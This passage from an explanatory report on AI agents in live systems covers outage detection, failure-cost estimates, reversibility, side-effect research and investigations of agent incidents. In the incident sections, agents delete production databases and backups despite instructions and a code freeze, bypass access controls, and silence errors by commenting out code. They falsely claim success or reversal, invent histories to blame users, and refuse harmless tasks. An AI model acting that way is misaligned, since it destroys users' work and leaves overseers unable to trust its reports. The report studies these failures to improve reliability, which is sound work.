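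According to the same statement, no alarms had warned the company about failing emergency calls. Surfing Complexity recounts that the later review found two alerts had gone off during the upgrade. Nokia's engineers took one for a false alarm caused by the work. Optus's staff asked Nokia whether the other was related to the upgrade, and nobody investigated further. Optus also monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid a failure confined to a few regions.

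Telstra, which answers emergency calls for the whole country, did not notice the Optus outage either. It saw no unusual change in call volumes, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. A call that fails inside Optus's network never reaches Telstra, so Telstra's equipment can work perfectly while callers get no answer.

Google built Detectr to find outages by using its Gemini models to read social media posts, customer support messages, product forums and similar sources. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, Detectr first removes irrelevant posts and sorts the rest into categories. It then groups reports that seem to describe the same problem, discards groups that look like noise, and writes a structured report for the team responsible.

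They give two reasons for using users' complaints. Engineers tend to add alerts after something has gone wrong, so alerts mostly catch kinds of failure that someone has seen before. Unusual measurements also don't always mean that users are having trouble, because launching a new feature can change traffic in ways that look like a fault. A complaint is more direct evidence that someone could not do what they wanted. In an episode of Google's podcast on reliability, one speaker said engineers had sometimes taken a couple of days to look at a problem customers had already reported, perhaps because the alerting system did not cover that unusual case.

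Teams in Google's Cloud, Ads, YouTube and Search businesses use Detectr, and for many outages it was the main way engineers learned of the problem. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, earlier detection and better understanding have cut the impact on customers by hundreds of hours in total. They don't say how many outages this total covers, so the reduction per outage is unclear. The results still show that a large company with very extensive telemetry was missing failures its users had noticed.

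User reports are also incomplete, because someone has to notice the problem, connect it with the right company and decide to complain. The drivers at the rental counters would have complained to the rental firm, since they had no reason to know about PocketOS or Railway. People whose old records have disappeared may not find out for months.

Detectr's designers treat the volume of related complaints as a sign of how serious a problem is, and the effort of complaining as a filter against noise. That probably works well for a video site, but less well when a failure harms a few people badly. During the 2025 outage, five people told an Optus call centre that their emergency calls weren't working, and their warnings were not passed on. A system that ranked problems by complaint volume could easily have put those five near the bottom.

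## What a failure costs and whether it can be undone

The agent in the storage case may know that 40,000 customers and 25 staff depend on "orders-old". To decide whether deleting the volume is worth the risk, it also needs a rough idea of how much they would lose, how likely the loss is, and how much of it somebody could repair afterwards.

### What goes into the cost

Lost business is usually the easiest cost of a failure to see. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that a ransomware attack in 2025 stopped online sales at the British retailer Marks & Spencer for 46 days, at an estimated cost of £300 million in lost sales. Such an estimate should leave out sales that are only delayed, because a customer who can't order at noon may order in the evening. It should also count lost profit rather than lost revenue, because the shop still has the goods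 it didn't sell.

Recovery work includes overtime, outside specialists and replacement equipment. Penalties include fines and the payments a company owes when it breaks its service commitments to customers. The cost of lost data is the expense of recreating it or, if that is impossible, the value its owners could have gotten from it. In 2025, a battery fire at a South Korean government facility permanently destroyed hundreds of terabytes of data whose value would be hard to estimate.

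Lost trust takes longer to appear. In the survey behind Splunk's *The Hidden Costs of Downtime* (2026), 81% of technology executives said their company had lost customers because of outages at least once in the past year. An estimate should count those customers' future orders as lost business or lost trust, but not both.

Harm to people is the effect of a failure most likely to be missing from a company's accounts. If a car rental firm lost a booking, its books would show the driver's refund but not the day the driver spent looking for another car. An agent that considers only what its own company would pay will therefore tend to underestimate how much harm a failure does.

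### Reliability targets and recovery objectives

Many companies have already written down how much failure they will accept by setting a service level objective, which is a target for how reliably a service works. For example, the shop might aim for 99.9% of attempts to order to succeed over any 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is its error budget, the share of attempts that can fail before it misses the target. If orders arrived evenly and every failure came from a complete outage, the budget would allow about 43 minutes of downtime, and a three-hour outage would use about four times that.

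Teams that have used up their error budget often postpone risky changes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that at Google, the risk assessment for an agent's proposed action accounts for the state of the error budget, ongoing releases, active incidents and the time of day.

An error budget is a quick guide to how much a short failure matters but, like user-minutes, it doesn't reflect what people needed the service for. It usually doesn't reflect lost data either, because a service can lose its records and still respond to every request.

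Recovery objectives partly fill that gap. A recovery time objective is the longest a company is prepared to wait for a service to return. A recovery point objective is the longest stretch of recent work it is prepared to lose. If the shop copies its orders every midnight and the volume disappears at 3 pm, it loses 15 hours of changes however fast it restores the copy. PocketOS got the rental firms working again fairly quickly, but from a copy that was three months old.

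These are targets, so they don't show what would happen in a real failure. A company may have a recovery time objective of four hours without ever having timed a restore.

### How EU rules classify an incident

Banks and other financial firms in the EU have to report major computer incidents to regulators under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets out seven criteria for deciding which incidents are major, which together make a useful official list of what matters in a failure.

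| Criterion | Main thresholds |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, more than 100,000 clients, or more than 10% of an average day's transactions |
| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints, a failure to meet regulatory requirements, or a loss of clients that materially affects the business |
| Duration and downtime | An incident longer than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime for a service that supports a critical function |
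| Geographical spread | An impact in at least two EU countries |
| Data losses | Damage to the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data that harms the firm's objectives or its compliance, or a malicious intrusion that may cause data losses |
| Critical services | An effect on critical functions or on regulated financial services, or a malicious intrusion |
| Economic impact | Costs and losses above €100,000 |

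An incident is major if it affects critical services and meets at least two of the other thresholds. A malicious intrusion that may cause data losses is enough by itself. Most firms must report incidents that happen within six months and share an apparent root cause as one major incident if together they meet the criteria. This rule suits AI agents well because copies of the same model can make the same small mistake many times.

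To work out economic impact, a firm adds up eight kinds of cost: stolen funds, replacement equipment and software, staff, contractual fees, compensation to customers, lost revenue, communication, and advice such as legal or forensic work. It leaves out routine maintenance, later improvements and insurance premiums, and does not subtract any money it gets back. A client's own losses are included only if the firm compensates the client, although the client also counts towards the first criterion. No criterion covers injury or death, which is understandable in rules for banks, but a hospital or a phone company would have to add one that does.

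If the shop came under these rules and ordering counted as a critical service, a three-hour outage for all 40,000 customers would meet the thresholds for clients and downtime, so the incident would be classed as major before anyone had worked out the financial loss. An agent could apply a test like this fairly easily, because customer numbers and repair times are often easier to look up than losses.

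### Surveys of outage costs

Most published figures for the cost of an outage come from companies that sell ways to prevent one. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, hired the research firm Oxford Economics to survey 2,000 executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest. The resulting estimate was $15,000 per minute of downtime and $300 million a year per company. Splunk's 2024 estimate was $9,000 a minute.

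New Relic, which sells monitoring software, surveyed more than 1,700 engineers and managers in 23 countries and reported a median cost of $2 million an hour for high-impact outages (New Relic, 2025). The Uptime Institute, which certifies and advises data centres, asked in its 2025 survey what respondents' most recent major outage had cost (Donnellan et al.). Only 94 people answered that question; 43% of them put the cost below $100,000, 37% between $100,000 and $1 million, and 20% higher.

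All these figures are respondents' own estimates, and the surveys asked about different things. Splunk counted slow service as downtime, while New Relic's figure covers only high-impact outages. Splunk calculated the cost per minute from respondents' estimates of how many incidents there were, what they cost in total and how long repairs took.

Splunk's figures come to about $5 million per incident at 60 incidents a year, while 80% of the Uptime Institute's respondents reported less than $1 million. Both surveys could be right, because Splunk studied much larger companies and a few enormous losses can raise an average far above the typical loss.

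An average cost per minute is a poor guide to what a particular service would lose at a particular hour. New Relic found a median outage cost of $1 million an hour among 147 retail respondents, half the overall figure. Its report on financial services is titled *$1.8 Million Per Hour*. The damage also depends on timing. New Relic says outages hurt a broadcaster's reputation most during series finales and live sport. A software failure at Barclays in early 2025 coincided with the deadline for British tax returns. More than half of transactions failed, and the bank paid millions of pounds in compensation.

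The averages also include costs unrelated to an agent's mistake, such as ransom payments, extortion and cyber insurance, which make up about a fifth of Splunk's total. Many costs don't grow by the minute. Data can disappear in the first second, and a fine may be the same after one hour as after three.

A three-hour outage would cost $2.7 million at Splunk's rate and $6 million at New Relic's. A detailed estimate for the shop, using invented figures, is $200,000.

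### Expected loss and the value of checking

A 2% chance of losing $200,000 has an expected loss of $4,000, the probability times the loss. A company that took many independent risks like this would lose about $4,000 per risk on average.

All the figures in the following example are invented, and they replace the rougher ones used earlier for the same volume. Deleting "orders-old" saves $300 if nobody needs it. There is a 2% chance that something does need it, in which case the failure costs $200,000:

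- $60,000 in lost business, from 40,000 customers going three hours without the shop at $0.50 per customer-hour
- $20,000 in recovery work
- $120,000 in lost data

The agent has four options.

| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the volume at once | 98% × $300 − 2% × $200,000 | −$3,706 |
| Leave it alone | No saving and no loss | $0 |
| Pay $50 for a conclusive check, then delete only if it is unused | 98% × $300 − $50 | $244 |
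| Pay $10 for a backup, then delete | 98% × $300 − 2% × $8,000 − $10 | $124 |

The backup cuts the loss to $8,000 because the company could restore the data and reopen the shop sooner. Checking is still better here because it prevents the outage. A conclusive check would be worth up to $294, the amount it is expected to save.

Deleting immediately breaks even only if the chance that the volume is in use is about 0.15%, or one in 668. The agent therefore needs good reason to think the chance is below 0.15%, and whether it is 2% or 5% makes no difference to the decision. Experience alone rarely provides such a reason. If an agent had deleted 1,000 similar volumes without harming anyone, the 95% upper limit on the risk would still be about 0.3%. Lowering that limit to the break-even point would take about 2,000 harmless deletions, assuming someone would have noticed any harm.

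Even then, deleting at once would only be as good as leaving the volume alone. Backing up is better than checking if the chance of use is below 0.5%, because the backup costs $40 less. Skipping the $10 backup makes sense only if that chance is below about one in 19,000.

In practice, a check may not be conclusive. If the $50 check misses one in ten of the volumes that are in use, the expected value falls from $244 to −$156, which is worse than leaving the volume alone. If the agent also makes a cheap backup before deleting, the expected value rises to about $218, because the backup covers the in-use volumes that the check misses.

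The loss estimate is also uncertain. At about 50 orders an hour, three hours without the shop means 150 failed orders, so $60,000 of lost business is $400 per order, which is high unless the orders are large or many customers never return. At $40 an order, the total loss would be $146,000, and deleting at once would still have an expected value of −$2,626. The example also leaves out penalties, lost trust and harm to people, which would raise the loss. The figures could be wrong by a wide margin in either direction without making immediate deletion a good choice.

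### Restoring data and undoing harm

Reversibility is how fully, how quickly and at what cost someone can undo an action's effects. Two ways of undoing the same action can differ a lot on these measures. For example, one backup might restore every file but take two days, while an older copy might be ready in ten minutes but be missing a month of orders.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring something exactly. There must be a full record of its earlier state. Whoever acts must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. The third requirement is that nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime.

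With a good backup, the deletion of "orders-old" could meet all three requirements until the ordering service restarts. After that, customers can't place orders, and some buy elsewhere. Restoring the volume brings back the old orders, but the 150 missed orders were never on it. The deletion could be fully reversible on Monday afternoon but, after an overnight restart, only partly reversible on Tuesday.

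Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes by how far they can be undone. Actions in the first class affect nothing outside the agent, and those in the second can be reversed exactly. In the third, a further step, such as a refund, can produce an acceptable substitute at a known and limited cost. Recovery in the fourth needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort, and actions in the fifth are irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi applied these classes to 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 were labelled irreversible, though the labels are drafts. One of the two researchers, working with an AI system, reviewed 148 labels, agreed with 75 and judged that in 67 cases the action was harder to reverse than the label indicated.

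Undoing an action can itself do damage. In one set of tests, an agent edited a file, and in eight cases another person then changed it too. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased that person's work in all eight. A method that merged the versions kept the later work in the four cases where it was in a different paragraph. In the other four, both edits were to the same line, and the method left the file alone for someone to sort out. In a similar test, restoring a database to its exact state before the agent acted deleted a row that somebody had added since. If the shop set up a replacement for "orders-old" and took new orders on it, restoring the old volume over it would erase those orders.

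*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that when an agent changes software, restoring the earlier code does not undo what the newer code has already done.

It also matters whether the agent would carry out the repair. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that AI agents had made during ordinary tasks, then had 12 models take over just after each error. The best model fully recovered 16% of the time without help, and 27% when given a description of the error and guidance on repairing it. To count as a full recovery, the model had to fix the error, leave everything else intact and finish the task, and in tests with a user it also had to tell the user what had gone wrong.

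The researchers found a working fix for 57 of the 129 errors, proved that 15 could not be fixed, and could not determine whether the other 57 could be. For 12 of the 57 errors with a known fix, no model made the correction. Even when agents completed the task, they often left the error in place. This happened in 40 of 84 successful runs in one of the three test environments, including some with a duplicate payment. An estimate of the cost of failure is therefore likely to be too low if it assumes the agent will fix its own errors.

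### Research on side effects

Researchers were studying unwanted and irreversible side effects before language models were put to work on servers. Much of the early work concerned reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward that usually covers only what its designer thought of. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give the example of an agent that breaks a vase because the vase is in the shortest path to its goal. A ban on irreversible actions would protect the vase, but it would also stop an agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette.

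They instead subtract a penalty from the reward:

reward − β × deviation

The deviation measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β sets how heavily that change is penalized. With this penalty, an agent would not break a vase to save a little time, but it would break eggs to make an omelette if the reward were large.

Choosing a baseline for measuring an agent's effects proved difficult. If the baseline is the state of the world at the start, the agent has a reason to prevent any irreversible change, so it might take sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened without the agent, it might save a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, collect its reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken had the agent not been there. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing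 nothing at that moment.

They also follow both possibilities over time to catch delayed effects. A case like "orders-old" needs this because the ordering service would be running immediately after the deletion either way.

To measure deviation, they use relative reachability, the average reduction in the agent's ability to reach each possible state of the world:

deviation = (1/N) × Σ max(R_baseline(s) − R_now(s), 0)

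N is the number of possible states, and R is how easily the agent can reach state s from the baseline or from the present. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can reach the state at all and 0 if it can't. If a system has ten possible states and a deletion makes four of them unreachable, the deviation is 0.4. An earlier measure depended only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline, so the penalty was the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

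*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) generalises the idea from states to goals. It gives the agent a set of extra goals and bases the penalty on how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve them. Deleting "orders-old" would reduce its ability to achieve a goal such as "take orders after a restart", although its task concerns only the storage bill. According to the abstract, which *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reprints, the agent behaved cautiously and effectively even when the extra goals were randomly generated. The tests used gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares.

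Both methods depend on the agent knowing what its actions do. If its model of the company doesn't link the volume to the ordering service, it will calculate little or no penalty for deleting the volume. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) argues that any model of a complex setting will leave something out. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, add that designers have trouble identifying negative side effects in advance. For an agent in a live system, finding missing links like this one probably matters more than choosing the best penalty.

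Later work has applied these ideas to agents that use tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites research in which programs learned which actions were irreversible by observing the order of events. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows any scoring function in place of the extra goals and adjusts the strength of the penalty during use, which guarantees a limit on how often bad outcomes occur in the long run.

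Other researchers now measure side effects directly, by comparing what an agent changed with what its user had authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) did this for 11 leading models on 201 office tasks. The models caused unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was highest for ambiguous requests, but it was still 8.4% on tasks where the request was clear and the way the data was organised made a mistake easy.

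### Harms that resist pricing and very large losses

In Splunk's survey, healthcare and life sciences had the lowest outage costs of nine industries, at $249 million per company a year. Technology companies had the highest, at $402 million. The survey measured what companies lose, which can understate the harm of a hospital outage, because a patient who waits longer for treatment may cost the hospital very little.

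One response is to put a price on such harm anyway, as governments do when they decide how much to spend on road safety. Leaving a harm out of the calculation amounts to pricing it at zero. The main objection is that an agent's price would be close to a guess, and the person harmed would have had no say in it. An agent also has no obvious right to risk a stranger's safety to lower a storage bill.

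The agent can often avoid putting a dollar value on a harm by asking how large the harm would have to be to change the decision. Counting such harm only strengthens the case against deleting "orders-old" at once. It could also change the case for backing the volume up and then deleting it, which leaves a 2% chance of a shorter outage. If that outage would do more than $6,200 worth of harm beyond the costs already counted, leaving the volume alone is better. An outage at a shop that sells medical supplies might easily do that much harm, so the shop's agent should check first or ask someone.

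Very large losses cause a different problem. Suppose deleting the volume also carries a one in 10,000 chance of a $50 million loss. That adds $5,000 to the $4,000 expected loss from the ordinary failure, so an agent that left it out would miss more than half of the total. But the records of a few hundred deletions are too few to estimate a one in 10,000 chance.

Donnellan and colleagues report that a ransomware attack on Jaguar in 2025 shut down its manufacturing for five weeks and caused losses of up to £1.9 billion. An agent's mistake is unlikely to cost that much, but a small company could fail after losing far less.

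Expected value also treats a certain loss of $4,000 as equal to a 2% chance of losing $200,000. That works for a large company because its losses average out over many decisions. But a company with $150,000 in the bank couldn't cover the larger loss, so it would be sensible to pay more than $4,000 to remove the risk. Losses also don't average out when they happen together. If a thousand copies of an agent wrongly judge the same kind of volume to be unused, many companies could lose data in the same week.

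### The cost of waiting

Leaving "orders-old" alone had an expected value of zero because nothing was wrong at the time. During an outage, doing nothing lets the harm continue, and every check delays the fix.

Suppose the shop is already down and losing $20,000 an hour. The agent has a fix that would work immediately but has a 5% chance of destroying the $120,000 of data, an expected loss of $6,000. It could first check whether the fix is safe and, if it isn't, use a harmless alternative that works just as fast. A ten-minute check is worth doing because it costs about $3,300 in lost business, but a 30-minute check costs $10,000, more than the expected loss it would prevent. The break-even point is 18 minutes.

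Google sets a limit of this kind on its AI Alert system, which gathers information about a fault before an engineer sees the alert. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, the system typically has about two minutes, because any delay in the fix is costly. Its agents search monitoring data, logs, recent changes and dependency graphs at the same time. They can only read, so their search cannot make the outage worse.

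The harm from a delay also depends on who is waiting. If people can't reach an emergency number, even a ten-minute check may be too long, and an agent may have to act on less evidence than it would normally need. It can still prefer a step that is easy to reverse. For example, if a full disk has stopped the ordering service, renting more space for a day would get it running again without deleting anything.

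## How missing context shows up in operational errors

Suppose the agent in the storage case deletes "orders-old", and the ordering service fails at its next restart. The company's engineers will find a missing volume and a deletion command, whatever the agent knew beforehand. Four different histories could have led to this evidence.

| What went wrong | How it could happen in the storage case | Evidence for it |
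|---|---|---|
| The fact was never available | The agent has no access to the start-up script, and no other record mentions the volume | Nothing the agent could open at the time contained the fact |
| The fact was available but not looked up | The agent could have opened the script and didn't | The log contains no request for a script the agent had permission to read |
| The fact was out of date or forgotten | The agent used last month's list of dependencies, or read the script early and lost the line when the surrounding program shortened the conversation | The record has an old date, or the line appears in an early prompt but not in the last one |
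| The fact was present and overridden | The agent had the line from the script in its prompt and deleted the volume anyway | The line appears in the prompt that came just before the deletion |

A failure caused by a missing fact needs a different repair from one caused by an overridden fact. A company that assumes a fact was missing when it was actually overridden may improve its documentation and then have the same outage again.

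### Working back from the deletion

An investigator with a full log can usually tell the four apart by starting at the end.

1. Read the prompt the model received just before it sent the deletion. If the fact is there and correct, the agent overrode it.
2. If the prompt contains an old version of the fact, the agent's information was out of date.
3. If the prompt doesn't mention the fact, search the earlier prompts. If it appears in one of them, the agent lost it along the way.
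4. If no prompt ever contained it, check what the agent could have opened at that moment. A readable source means the agent did not look the fact up. If there was no such source, the fact was never available.

Investigators of an agent's error need to know what information the agent could access when it made the error. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a customer support agent that normally reads a customer's order history before giving advice. The system that stores the histories limits how often the agent can request them, so the agent sometimes can't get one and gives generic advice instead. An investigator who tested the connection the next day would find it working and might wrongly conclude that the agent had not tried to retrieve the history.

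Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information around it. Cognitive errors are visible failures to observe something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice; the term doesn't assume that the agent thinks like a person. To connect an incident with its causes, Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep the prompts, the model's written reasoning, the information its tools returned, and the state of those tools before and after use.

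Outsiders rarely see any of this, because public incident databases draw mainly on news articles and voluntary reports, which leave out the logs. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default, and some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the developer stored nothing. If the ordering service restarts every six weeks, the log of the deletion could be gone before anyone notices a problem.

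Even a complete log may not show whether a model registered a line in its prompt and went ahead anyway, or missed the line because the prompt was very long. To help distinguish the two, the investigator could rerun the last step many times with the same version of the model, then repeat the runs with the line moved somewhere prominent. If the deletions stop, the model had probably overlooked the line, and if they continue, it probably gave the line little weight. This test requires access to the original model and its settings, which is why Ezell and colleagues also ask developers to give investigators a secure way to use them.

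### Asking the agent what happened

The quickest way to investigate is to ask the agent why it acted, as Crane did after the PocketOS deletion. Such answers are weak evidence, because the model writes them after a complaint and has no separate record of what produced its earlier choice.

Reasoning that a model wrote before it acted is better evidence because nobody had complained yet. Ezell and colleagues caution that even this reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action.

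Some explanations that agents give for their errors are false. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes an agent that excused a skipped step by saying it had relied on "visual scanning", an ability it does not have. Another agent caused a crash, invented a history of code changes to explain it, and later told the user, "I tried to blame the user instead of admitting I broke it." The confession sounds more honest than the invented history, but the same model wrote both, and it confessed after the user had challenged it.

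An agent's explanation can still be a useful lead. If the agent replies that it never read the documentation, someone can check that against the log in a minute or two.

### What 547 reported failures have in common

Al Hasan and Biswas carried out the broadest of these studies of ordinary coding work that went wrong. They collected 16,586 public user reports, called issues, from GitHub, a site where developers share code. The issues covered 13 AI coding models and tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues described real safety failures, leaving 789. Al Hasan and two annotators read those and confirmed 547. The study covers only unintended harm during normal use, not deliberate attacks.

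Of the 547 failures, 326 were rated high or critical. The 150 critical failures did immediate and irreversible harm, while the 176 high ones were severe but could be repaired with a lot of manual work.

A failure could have several labels. The most common label was breaking an explicit instruction, with 221 cases. Destructive operations, in which an agent permanently deleted data, code or system files without authorisation, came second with 134. In 100 cases the agent got around an access control, and in 86 it claimed to have done something without evidence that it had.

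In 89 cases, classified as contextual forgetting, agents lost track of how their workspace had changed or of limits the user had set earlier. In one case, an agent relied on a notes file that was eight days old, concluded that a website's login system was broken, and proposed deleting working code to rebuild something that already existed. The agent wrote, "I would have broken a working production system." The notes were out of date, but the agent could have checked the live code, which was correct.

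The study also assigned contributing factors. Al Hasan and Biswas did not use the four failures described above, so the last column is only an approximate match.

| Contributing factor | Failures | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a user's constraint in favour of the main task | 244 | Overridden, or forgotten in a long session |
| Treating sensitive files, such as stored passwords, like any other file | 141 | Overridden, because the agent had the file but missed its significance |
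| Acting on a false picture of the system | 136 | Not looked up, or out of date |
| Setting up tools from general knowledge without checking the local system | 134 | Not looked up |
| Making an error message disappear without fixing its cause | 122 | Overridden |
| Failing to retrieve the system's true state in long or repeated sessions | 105 | Out of date or forgotten |
| Wrongly treating a harmless task as forbidden | 15 | None |

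These counts add up to 897, or about 1.6 factors per failure, so the rows can't be read as shares of a whole. No factor covers facts that were never available. That may partly reflect hindsight, because whoever files a report already knows the missing fact and can easily feel that the agent should have known it too.

A single incident can also combine several kinds of error. A developer asked an agent to patch a live service and told it, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system would not start. It also added a software library without checking whether the library worked on that hosting service, and the live system crashed. It then told the developer that it had reversed the configuration change when it had not. The agent lacked information about the library's compatibility, but it had been told not to change existing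 code.

### The $2,400 database

One failure in the study led to overspending rather than an outage. A developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a 35-megabyte development dataset, about the size of a few phone photos. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month and duplicated other services the developer already had. It gave no warning about the price. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for a set-up that should have cost roughly $30.

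Al Hasan and Biswas report that the agent never checked the size of the data, the available prices or the existing services, all of which it could have looked up. The database alone would have cost $2,250 over six months, so checking the dataset's size against the price list would have prevented most of the loss.

The set-up worked, which is probably why nobody noticed the loss for so long. It grew by several hundred dollars a month because the agent had reported success, even though nothing broke. Earlier calculations in the storage case assumed that the cost of failure arises when something breaks.

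### Consequences and timing

The most common consequence was system degradation, from a broken feature to a crash, with 411 failures. Data loss followed with 170, security breaches with 101 and financial loss with 48. Another 18 left users without a working feature, and 11 created a legal or compliance risk. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute the financial losses mainly to agents renting more computing resources than they needed. But they labeled only two failures that way, so most of the 48 must have had another cause.

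More than 65% of the failures happened while agents were fixing bugs or setting up systems, both of which involve making changes. When an agent couldn't complete such a task, it often kept modifying the system or reported success without evidence, instead of stopping to ask.

Labels for contextual forgetting peaked at 22 in September 2025 and fell every month after that, to five in January 2026. The total number of labels rose from 99 in October to 179 in December, so a general drop in reporting doesn't explain the decline well. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that it happened because newer models could read more text at once, but they could not test this because many reports did not record which model the user had.

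### Why the study gives no failure rate

People file issues when something goes wrong, especially when it goes badly wrong. Nobody files one to report that an agent found a volume in use and left it alone. The study therefore has 547 failures but no count of successful runs. The failure rate would be about one in 18 if those failures came from 10,000 runs, and about one in 183,000 if they came from 100 million.

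The same problem affects comparisons inside the study. Bug fixing may appear often because it is dangerous to leave to an agent or because developers give agents a lot of bugs to fix. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute the many Claude Code reports to the tool's popularity and busy issue page. They accept that their data can't show how likely any task is to fail. Their claim that the risk of catastrophic failure "scales directly with environmental autonomy" is plausible but goes further than the data allow. The 60% of failures rated high or critical is also a share of what people chose to report, and many small errors probably went unreported.

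Issues also leave out much of the evidence needed to identify a cause. Users often omit the original prompt for privacy, and few attach a full log. Some of the study's evidence for causes comes from what agents wrote afterwards. For example, Al Hasan and Biswas quote an agent that admitted "taking shortcuts by commenting out code", meaning it had disabled code without repairing it. Somebody could check that admission against the code, but it is much harder to tell from a public report whether an agent dropped an instruction because it forgot it or because it favoured the main task.

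They also tried to separate failures of the model from failures of the program around it, such as letting the agent work outside its assigned folder. In a sample of 15 failures, they attributed nine to the model and six to the program, a result they consider preliminary.

Despite these limitations, the study is good evidence that agents keep making these mistakes in ordinary work, but it doesn't support a reliable estimate of how often.

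### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was using the agent to build an app. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Al Hasan and Biswas note that the agent deleted it during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, after running unauthorised commands.

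Lemkin says he repeatedly told the agent not to make changes without permission, so the agent most likely had the instruction in its prompt and acted against it. A long session could have pushed the instruction out of the prompt, but that is less likely because Lemkin kept repeating it, and only the log could rule it out.

Afterwards, the agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He then restored it. The agent had evidently not checked whether a restore would work, though it could have. An owner who believed the agent might have given up or started rebuilding the records by hand.

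### The Terraform deletion

Terraform is a program that creates and removes cloud services according to a written description. It lists what it manages in a state file. In March 2026 the press reported on an account by Alexey Grigorev, who runs a platform for free data courses. He had been using Claude Code and Terraform to move another website to Amazon's cloud.

Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated his existing services as if they didn't exist and began creating duplicates. The agent had no access to the old computer, so the file's record of those services was not available to it at this stage.

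Grigorev noticed the duplicates and asked the agent to remove them. He also supplied files from the old computer, including the missing state file, which listed the course platform's live services. The agent switched to that file and used Terraform to destroy everything listed in it. This deleted the platform's live database, with about two and a half years of student work, and its automatic backups. Amazon found a surviving copy and restored it about a day later.

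Before the deletion, the agent could have checked what the file covered, so it most likely didn't look. If it had already printed that list into its own prompt, it overlooked or overrode the information instead. Grigorev blamed himself for relying too heavily on the agent and not reviewing its plan before it ran. His explanation fits either case, because a person reviewing the plan could have caught either mistake.

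### Amazon's disputed outages

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had been involved in a 13-hour interruption the previous December. The interruption affected a service that Amazon's cloud customers in part of China use to track their spending. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in.

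Amazon disputed the cause and blamed user error, specifically access controls that gave an engineer broader permissions than expected. It said the involvement of an AI tool was a coincidence and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change.

Excessive permissions explain why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose to. Neither account establishes whether Kiro knew that customers were relying on the service, so there is too little evidence to assign this outage to any of the four failures.

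In March the newspaper reported on a series of outages at Amazon's online shop and on an internal note that linked some of them to AI-assisted changes. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and that only one involved AI tools. It said that in that incident an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

If Amazon is right, this is a clear case of out-of-date information, although an engineer took the action. "Not caused by AI" is ambiguous here, because the tool did not make the change, but the engineer might not have made it without the tool's advice. Amazon sells these tools, so it has an obvious interest in a narrow definition, while a newspaper has some interest in a broad one.

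### A virtual machine deleted in a test

Researchers have a better chance of separating the four failures when an agent deletes something in a test, because they built the test environment and can record everything. For example, during tests with TheMCPCompany, a benchmark that gives agents thousands of tools for office and cloud tasks, an agent deleted a virtual machine, a rented computer that runs as software on a provider's hardware.

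An agent with tools for managing a cloud account can normally inspect a machine before deleting it. This makes it less likely that the technical facts were unavailable, and more likely that the agent failed to look or went ahead regardless. Telling those two apart would require knowing whether the agent inspected the machine first and whether the task told it to keep the machine. A test like this can't show whether the agent would have considered the machine's users, because there were none.

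### The November 2026 outages

American organisations had a series of outages over several days from 12 November 2026. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists a Microsoft failure that affected email for millions of people, a nationwide halt to flights, problems for Chase customers trying to access their money, and failures at Apple and on a classified National Security Agency (NSA) network.

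*Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes an indirect effect of AI. AI models had been finding security flaws in software very quickly, organisations hurried to install the fixes, and the volume of updates overwhelmed some of their systems. Many people had suspected AI, and the headline makes its role sound more direct than the article does.

There is fairly good evidence of a surge in fixes. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 flaws, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Stanciuc cites, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model exposed.

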